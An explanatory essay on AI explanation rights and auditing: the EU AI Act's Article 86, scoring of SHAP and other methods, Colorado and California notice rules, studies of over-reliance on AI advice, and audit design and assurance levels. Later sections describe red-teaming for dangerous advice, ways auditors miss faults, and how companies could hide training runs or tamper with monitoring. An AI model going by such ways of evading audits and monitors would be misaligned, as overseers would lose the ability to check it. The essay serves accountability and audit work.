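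The amendment did not delay Article 86. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and its wording is unchanged. It has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the amendment left in place, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also notes.

The right may have no practical effect until December 2027. The rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in Section 1, so a bank could argue that no system has that status yet. It has a stronger argument under the amended Article 111, which says that the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit scoring program in use today was on the market before that date. Read literally, Article 86 gives the loan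 applicant nothing for now, although a court might try to avoid a reading that leaves in force a right nobody can use.

The exemption can also continue after the delay ends, because it applies to the type and model of a system. A developer that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. A developer therefore has a reason to launch early and postpone redesigns, even ones that would fix a fault. The GDPR right that CK used does not depend on any of these dates.

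### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

The AI Act does not specify which explanation method a bank should use. To help with that choice, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against the Act's articles, rating each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They took first estimates from ChatGPT, checked them against the literature and changed every one. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties got a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

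Methods that can't do the job at all drop out first. Article 86 calls for explanations of single decisions after the event, which excludes partial dependence plots because they show only average effects. For the remaining methods, the calculation has three parts:

- faithfulness, the average of two ratings: whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant factors, and whether it includes all the relevant ones
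- robustness, a weighted average of stability (weight 1) and resistance to manipulation (weight 0.5)
- simplicity, a single rating for how few factors the explanation contains.

Dividing each result by 5 puts it on a scale up to 1, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the three parts. SHAP's ratings are 5 and 5 for the first part, 4 and 4 for the second, and 3 for the third. These become 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60, which average 0.80. The table applies the same formula to the published ratings of four other methods. Anchors produces short if-then rules that nearly always give the same result as the model, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a larger set of rules, and DiCE produces counterfactuals.

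| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Article 11 (0.76) and for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84). Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and turning the results into simpler rules or trees for readers who need them.

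They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ratings only compare the methods with one another. A bank can also apply a good method badly, for example by choosing poor settings for SHAP. The Act also requires things that no explanation method supplies, such as human oversight and control over data quality.

The arithmetic gives further reasons for caution. Anchors comes second for Article 86 because its perfect rating for simplicity makes up for the lowest possible rating for stability, even though the researchers treat stability as mandatory. An applicant is unlikely to be satisfied with short reasons that might change if the bank ran the method again. The researchers found that moving the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2 did not change the rankings, but they did not test changes to the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights.

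The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the phone contract case. The Court of Justice was interpreting the GDPR, not the AI Act, but the one form of explanation it singled out was what the result would have been with different data. DiCE provides that explanation directly and scores 0.67. SHAP scores 0.80, yet an applicant often can't tell from SHAP shares whether changing a factor would have helped her.

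### American notices

People who are refused a loan in the United States can still rely on Regulation B, even though the CFPB has withdrawn its circular on complex algorithms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied the report.

Colorado and California extend explanation requirements well beyond credit decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states' rules in *A view from DC*, and the table gives the main points.

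| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, with data on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or with more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data |
| Part the software plays | Its output materially influences the decision | It replaces human decision-making |
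| Areas covered | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, and essential government services and benefits | The first five of these |
| Notice before use | A statement that the organisation uses such a system, and how to learn more | The kinds of data that affect the output, how the business uses the output, what any human does, and how to opt out or get more information |
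| Information afterwards | After an adverse outcome: a plain description of the decision, the system's part in it, and the person's rights | On request: the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used that output |

California's and Colorado's laws differ most in how they treat human involvement. If a loan officer understands the applicant's score, reads the rest of the file and has the authority to approve the loan despite the score, California's rules don't apply, because the software has not replaced the officer. Colorado's law still applies if the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. California also requires that people be told more in advance, while Colorado requires a detailed notice only after a bad result, though people don't have to request it.

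People in both states can act on this information. In Colorado, they can ask to have incorrect personal data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for what the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* calls "meaningful human review". California businesses must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

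Colorado's SB 26-189 has a separate provision for lenders that already send federal refusal notices, according to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations*. A state working group had earlier proposed letting lenders put everything in one notice, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* reports.

### Whether the dates will hold

When Zweifel-Keegan's comparison appeared on 20 November 2026, neither litigation nor rulemaking had changed the 1 January 2027 start date in either state, though Colorado's date is less secure.

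Colorado had passed a broader law, SB 24-205, in 2024. The AI company xAI sued over it in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports. The state replaced it with SB 26-189 in May. The new law drops the compulsory risk management programmes and impact assessments and concentrates on disclosure, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Colorado therefore kept an explainability requirement while dropping broader duties to prevent harm.

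Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit could delay the new law, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that it was continuing. The start date also depends on whether the state's Attorney General finishes the detailed rules in time, according to Davis Polk. The office published a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

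### What Colorado's draft rules would add

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives deployers 30 days after an adverse decision to send a notice stating the specific principal reasons for it. "Internal standards or policies" would be too vague, but an applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough.

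If the system inferred something about the person, such as her social class from her job history and neighbourhood, the notice must identify the inference and the data used to make it. If a score was a principal reason, the notice must disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit learns that a program rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, using the tenant's rental history and credit score. The notice must also describe what any human reviewer did.

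This is more than Regulation B requires, but in a Colorado notice, as in a federal one, a bank could still name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The draft does require notices to be accurate and not misleading, which a bank would have trouble guaranteeing if it simply repeated a language model's account of its own reasoning.

Under the draft, developers would have to give deployers instructions, where appropriate, for finding the main factors behind a particular output. A company that builds a product on another developer's language model would have to obtain that developer's documentation as far as possible and pass it on to its customers. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that employers in Colorado couldn't use a tool whose vendor can't produce the principal reasons for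 an individual output. The CFPB's withdrawn circular would have limited lenders' choice of models in much the same way.

The draft lets a developer withhold trade secrets if it cites its legal authority for doing so and supplies enough information in some other form. The developer therefore decides, at least at first, what counts as enough. The European Court of Justice's approach has the advantage that a judge or an official sees the secret material before deciding what the person may know.

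### Objections to the Colorado draft

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports complaints from technology, banking and other business groups that the rules could conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply. Crenshaw (2026) makes the most detailed objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October version of the rules.

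Timing is the simplest of these. Final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect, and the Attorney General's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least twelve months, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also wants the state to publish an estimate of the cost. These requests are reasonable, because a company can't quickly get reasons out of a system that its developer never designed to provide them.

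The Chamber also objects to the draft's test for whether software influenced a decision. The October version presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw replies that agreement is not causation. If a loan officer working alone would agree with the program in 90 cases out of 100, the presumption would still cover all 90. Crenshaw is right, but the bank can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. The bank also has the records and the staff who made the decision, while the applicant has neither. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the side with the evidence, provided that a bank with honest records can meet it at little expense.

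The Chamber believes that disclosing scores could let people work out how a model operates. With a model as simple as the one in the invented loan example, four applicants with the four possible files could compare their scores of 700, 680, 640 and 580 and deduce the entire model. A program with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct from a few applicants' scores. The Chamber would have deployers disclose the kinds of data behind a score instead of the score itself, but CK would then never have discovered that her score contradicted the decision to refuse her.

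The October draft also requires deployers to name their sources of personal data, including specific data brokers, courts and employers. The Chamber says large companies with many suppliers can't trace every source and would prefer to name categories such as "public records". A category is of little use to an applicant who needs to know where to send a correction. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to name only whoever supplied the data directly to the deployer, would at least give the applicant someone to contact first.

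Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In joint comments, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the draft as a step forward but objected that some provisions would let deployers evade their responsibilities. Under the test for material influence, for example, a bank might have an officer glance at each file, record an "independent" review, and then send no notice. Narrowing the presumption as the Chamber asks would make this easier, because the Attorney General would have to prove that a score had affected a decision that only the bank's staff had witnessed.

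## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Laws that require explanations assume that people can do something useful with them. When a bank's scoring program recommends refusing a car loan, the loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. If the loan is refused, the applicant has to decide whether to dispute the decision or change something and apply again. An engineer may want to know whether the program has a fault. A chart of the program's average behaviour could help the engineer, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case.

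### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI system, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. A loan officer might claim to distrust an AI system and still follow its advice every time.

Counting how often people agree with a program doesn't measure over-reliance either. If the program is right in 80 cases out of 100, an officer who follows it without opening a file will also be right in 80. Most experiments therefore have people decide alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

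- Among cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the AI's answer?
- Among cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, how often did the person stick to the right answer?

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 46 doctors corrected wrong answers and kept right ones when a language model helped them with dermatology questions. Ideally, both rates would be 100 per cent. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64 per cent), and when the model wrongly contradicted a correct answer, they kept it in 31 of 48 (65 per cent). Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model's help.

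Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

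### Readable models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can read a model are better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions predicted nearly identical prices, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

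People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, although following them would usually have made their estimates more accurate.

One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

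The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in, and two further experiments support this. When participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A bank could similarly have officers record a provisional decision before they see the score, and flag unusual files for them. The participants were members of the public rather than professional valuers, so a bank should test these changes on its own staff first.

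### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Several early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI alone did better than the people it assisted, so people may have improved just by following its advice more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

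On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88 per cent of the time. On every task, no kind of explanation, even one written by a human expert, made people significantly more accurate than showing the AI's answer and confidence level alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

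*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

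The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time helped people identify birds and fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 per cent on the birds alone and 90 per cent with help. On the reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Banks usually buy a scoring program because they expect it to predict defaults better than their officers can, so combining the two may produce worse predictions than using the program alone.

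Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found a possible reason why explanations did so little. Participants in most studies never found out whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn when to believe the AI. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the plausible range included zero. This evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself. Bansal and colleagues gave immediate feedback, and explanations still added no benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence level.

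If people need feedback to benefit from explanations, lending is a bad place to rely on them. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Experiments with newer models

Language models can write a full argument for an answer, which ought to be more useful than a few highlighted words. Three recent experiments compared language models' advice with and without an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used LSAT questions with answers and explanations from ChatGPT-5. The advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) drew on more than one kind of data.

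| Experiment | Right advice accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong advice corrected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

In the first two experiments, explanations led people to accept more correct advice but did not make them better at correcting wrong advice. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only its answers. They also did better than the model, which got 60 per cent of the questions the researchers selected right. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. People who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong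 answers.

One likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, whereas someone reading an explanation about the population of Brazil has to trust the figures. Loan files fall somewhere in between, since an officer can check whether the applicant missed a payment but can't tell from the file whether a short address history makes default more likely.

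Cohen and colleagues also found that explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. They gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's answer first, then an explanation in words or as a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after people saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that, among people reading chains of thought with deliberate errors, agreement and trust were associated with poorer detection of the errors.

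Linking to sources may work better than explaining. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent, although people clicked on them only 28 per cent of the time. But a misleading source can do harm. When the dermatology model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of its citations supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so some of the gap may be because the wrong answers that seemed well supported were also more plausible.

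The results for other medical specialists are mixed too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw just a diagnosis. Some of this may be because the advice was more accurate, as GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it wasn't significant in cases where all versions of the advice were equally correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7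 per cent. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

In the most worrying experiment for risk reduction, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from systematically biased models. Their accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points when they saw the biased predictions alone, and by about 9 when they also saw explanations, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly didn't act on this evidence of bias.

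A bank therefore shouldn't assume that an officer who sees an explanation will catch the program's mistakes. It could test this by giving its officers 200 old files with known outcomes, including 40 where the program's recommendation was wrong, and showing explanations for a random half of the files. If the officers miss as many mistakes with explanations as without, the bank needs another safeguard.

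### Whether applicants can use what they learn

None of these experiments followed people who had been refused something, so they don't show whether explanations lead to corrections, appeals or reversals. A bank or regulator could test this by randomly varying which kind of letter refused applicants get, then counting the disputes, corrected files and reversed decisions for each kind.

A notice helps correct a wrong decision only if the recipient recognises the error, complains and gets the decision reversed. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of errors in their files. If 30 of the 50 recognise the error from the letter, 15 complain and the bank reverses 12 refusals, the letters have helped at most 12 people, and fewer if some would have complained anyway. A clearer letter would help more people recognise the error, but it wouldn't make complaining easier or the bank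 more willing to admit a mistake. Complaining can also take years, as it did for CK in the Austrian phone contract case.

Explanations can also fail because people don't understand them. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but got text with some words highlighted. Most borrowers would probably understand a SHAP chart no better. A plain list of reasons, such as an American refusal notice, is much easier to read, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

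### Justification instead of explanation

Górski argues that the law should require AI decisions to be justifiable, because even a clear technical explanation doesn't give applicants the information they need. Explanation methods began as a way for engineers to understand and improve their models, so they describe a calculation. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the facts of the case, the legal rules and contract terms that apply, and the argument that leads from these to the refusal.

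The main analogy is with a judge. People expect a judgment to give reasons that stand up to criticism, not to describe the judge's mood or neural activity, even though these may have affected the outcome. A judge who relies on an expert witness also can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

Górski finds support for this in the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles applicants to an explanation of the "significance" and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. On this reading, the directive also replaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

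The proposal would probably give applicants something easier to argue with. But a bank can write a good justification afterwards for almost any refusal, and nobody can check it without knowing what the bank based its decision on. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the woman that she missed a payment, that missed payments are a recognised sign of risk, and that it is free to refuse risky loans. In the invented scoring model, an applicant whose only fault is a missed payment scores 640 and gets the loan. The bank has justified refusing her without revealing that her short address history made the difference.

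The analogy with judges also has limits. An appeal court can decide the case again on the facts and the law, so the first judge's real motives often don't matter. A lender has much more discretion, and could give good reasons for either approving or refusing many applications. The actual reason also matters under discrimination law, and a sound justification can hide it.

Despite the paper's title, Górski still gives explanations a role and proposes a right to both a technical explanation and a legal justification. A language model might draft the justification from the case file and the output of explanation methods. That order seems right. The bank should first test which factors changed the result, then write a justification that uses only those factors. The applicant would get the justification, and a regulator could ask for the test results.

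### Finding faults in a model

Engineers are in a better position than loan officers or applicants to benefit from explanations, because they can run the model as often as they like and treat an explanation as a clue. An engineer misled by an explanation may waste an afternoon, whereas an applicant may lose her chance of a loan. According to Górski, banks that use readable models value the readability mainly because it helps them improve the models and supports internal development.

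The biased medical models show how the same explanation can help an engineer more than a clinician. A clinician diagnosing a patient sees one highlighted image and has to decide whether it matters. An engineer who sees low bone density highlighted in many elderly patients can suspect that the model is using signs of age as a shortcut, then test this by comparing its predictions for older and younger patients with similar lungs. The apartment experiments suggest the same difference between using a model and checking it. A $350,000 bonus for every bathroom is easier to spot and question when checking a formula than when pricing an apartment.

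The researchers in that medical experiment already knew about the bias, but explanations can also help people find unknown faults. For example, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations helped Anthropic's staff find the half-translated training data behind its replies in Russian.

These faults were fairly easy to recognise once someone looked, because bone density and Russian were plainly out of place. But a scoring program's use of short address histories looks sensible, even if it mostly penalises recent immigrants. The engineer would have to compare the program's decisions across groups of applicants to discover that.

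## What an audit is and what an auditor can find

An engineer who compares approval rates for recent immigrants with those for other applicants has run a test. An audit needs four parts, and a test on its own supplies only some of the second:

- Criteria, which somebody fixes before anyone knows the results. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, define them as conditions that an auditor can verify or observe and that a system must meet to comply with a law or standard. "The program is fair" doesn't qualify, because two competent auditors could look at the same data and disagree. "Women get loans at least 80 per cent as often as men with similar finances" does.
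- Evidence that bears on the criteria. The auditor has to check that it is true and that there is enough of it.
- An auditor who answers for the conclusion. If the work is careless, a named person or firm can lose its accreditation or face a lawsuit.
- A report that gives the conclusion and enough of the reasoning for readers to judge how far to rely on it.

Statistics can help show how much evidence is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the program treats men and women alike, and asks how often chance would produce results like these if the presumption were true. If the bank approves 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women with similar finances, chance would produce a gap that large about 14 per cent of the time, so the auditor can't conclude much. With 400 of 1,000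 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the gap is still ten points, but chance would produce it only about three times in a million.

Whoever wants to overturn the presumption carries the burden of proof. A regulator could instead presume that the program discriminates and require the bank to prove it doesn't, but that is a legal rather than a statistical choice.

An auditor also needs a large sample to show that a problem is rare. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot contain no dangerous advice, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains any. A chatbot that has 30 million conversations a month could still have almost 30,000 dangerous ones.

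### Examinations that resemble audits

A red team that spends two weeks trying to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot may find ten examples but have no standard for judging them. The same work could be used as evidence in an audit with a set criterion, such as that no skilled tester should be able to get working instructions for a nerve agent within 100 hours.

An impact assessment produces a list of risks, whereas an audit produces a finding that the system does or doesn't meet the audit's criteria. Canada's rules for federal departments are a borderline case. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. Cen and Alur list this among legally required audits, and the fixed questions do resemble criteria. However, the department answers them about itself, and the answers indicate how risky the system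 is rather than whether it meets a standard.

Certification can follow an audit. In the procedure Lam and colleagues propose, the certificate comes last and records whether the system passed. A body that issues certificates in return for a fee and a completed form is certifying systems without auditing them.

Investigations by journalists are harder to classify. Lam and colleagues exclude outside tests done without adequate access to the system, while Cen and Alur count journalists and non-profits among possible auditors. A newspaper might set a clear criterion, submit 1,000 invented loan applications and publish the results under its reporters' names. Such an investigation has all four parts. Calling it an audit with limited evidence seems more useful than denying that it is one, because readers can then ask what the evidence supports.

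### Auditing a model, a system or an organisation

An auditor at the bank could examine the scoring model alone, the whole lending system as it runs, or how the bank manages it. Each of these audits would miss a different kind of fault.

| What the auditor examines | A fault this could find | A fault this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Women get lower scores than men with the same finances | The bank's software gives the model out-of-date addresses |
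| The system in use | Out-of-date addresses, or a badly chosen pass mark | Some branches still use an older program |
| The organisation | Any employee can change the pass mark | A bias in the scores that nobody at the bank has noticed |

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about a whole company that rests on an examination of one part. It describes four ways in which this can happen at companies that build the most capable models:

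- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model runs inside the company or at one customer's data centre.
- The model stays the same, but the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- The parts are safe and the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions. The reverse also happens, since good controls can keep a dangerous model fairly safe.
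- The public product is secure, but the stored weights are easy to steal.

The paper therefore recommends that auditors assess the company as a whole, including its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. This makes sense for a company with dozens of models, some of them unreleased. But an auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers could approve a well-run company with a biased model, so someone still has to test the individual models and systems. For a bank with one scoring program, it may be enough to audit the system in use and ask a few questions about who can change it.

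### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a regulator requires the bank to have its car loan program audited for discrimination against women. To set the scope, the auditor first sends out a questionnaire and talks to staff to learn what the program does and what surrounds it. The auditor and the bank agree that the audit will cover the model, the pass mark and the data supply, but not the bank's mortgage program. The report must state and explain this exclusion.

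Lam and colleagues give a worked example of audit criteria based on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. The example has 14 criteria: eight about the calculation, three about who in the company is responsible for bias, and three about whether the company has assessed the risks.

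The extra criteria exist because the calculation involves choices that can hide a problem. A company might count a candidate as selected when they get an interview, or only when they get the job. In one of their examples, a company's risk assessment shows that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who reads this knows to ask whether the calculation takes page position into account, but probably wouldn't think to ask after seeing only the selection figures.

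The auditor and the bank then sign an access agreement, which gives the auditor two years of decisions, a copy of the program to run, and interviews with the people who built it and the loan officers who use it.

An auditor can run tests or check tests that the bank has run, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer checking, partly because it is cheaper and partly because auditors who run their own tests may be poor judges of them. They accept that running the tests gives better protection against rubber-stamping. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. This is the better way to find unknown faults, because an auditor who only checks the bank's tests will miss whatever the bank didn't think to test.

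In this case, the auditor takes 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar finances and finds that the bank approved 620 of the men and 480 of the women. Women got loans 77 per cent as often as men (0.48 ÷ 0.62), so the program fails the 80 per cent criterion.

Before publication, the bank reads the draft and may correct factual errors. It points out that 40 of the women whom the auditor counted as refused had withdrawn their applications. Without them, the bank approved 480 of 960 women, or 50 per cent, and the ratio rises to a passing 81 per cent. But the auditor also checks the men's files and finds that 40 of the men had withdrawn too. The bank approved 620 of the remaining 960 men, so the ratio falls back to 77 per cent. The bank's correction was true, but accepting it without checking the men's files would have reversed the finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends recording a company's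 objections and the auditor's replies, so that readers can see what changed between the draft and the final version.

In the final report, the auditor states which criteria the program met, gives an overall opinion, and describes the scope, the evidence and any access the bank refused. The public may get a shorter version without trade secrets or customers' data.

### Four levels of assurance

The report should also state how much confidence readers can have in its conclusion. An assurance level indicates this by describing what the auditor was able to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels for frontier AI companies. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

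| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, and a little internal information | The tests found no glaring problem in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety documents, logs and interviews | The company ran its tests and followed its release rules as it said | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
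| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | The finding is very likely true, and no large training run went undisclosed | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, hardware inspection and unannounced visits | The company complies, even if it has been trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

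When the paper appeared in January 2026, level 1 was the highest level that audits had reached. The paper projected that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of that year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect secrets. Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and both dates were very uncertain. The paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

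Audits get harder most sharply when the auditor has to detect deception. An auditor at level 1 or 2 can catch an honest mistake by comparing documents with test results, but a dishonest company can supply documents that match the results. To detect a secret training run, for example, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and trustworthy records explain only 70, the other 30 might have gone into an undeclared model.

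An auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level doesn't mean that the company did well. The levels are informed judgements about what auditors could find with a given amount of time and access. These judgements draw on fields such as accounting and arms control, and are not based on measured detection rates.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gave to other possible words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter everything in the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model: code, training data, documentation and the results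 of the developer's own tests.

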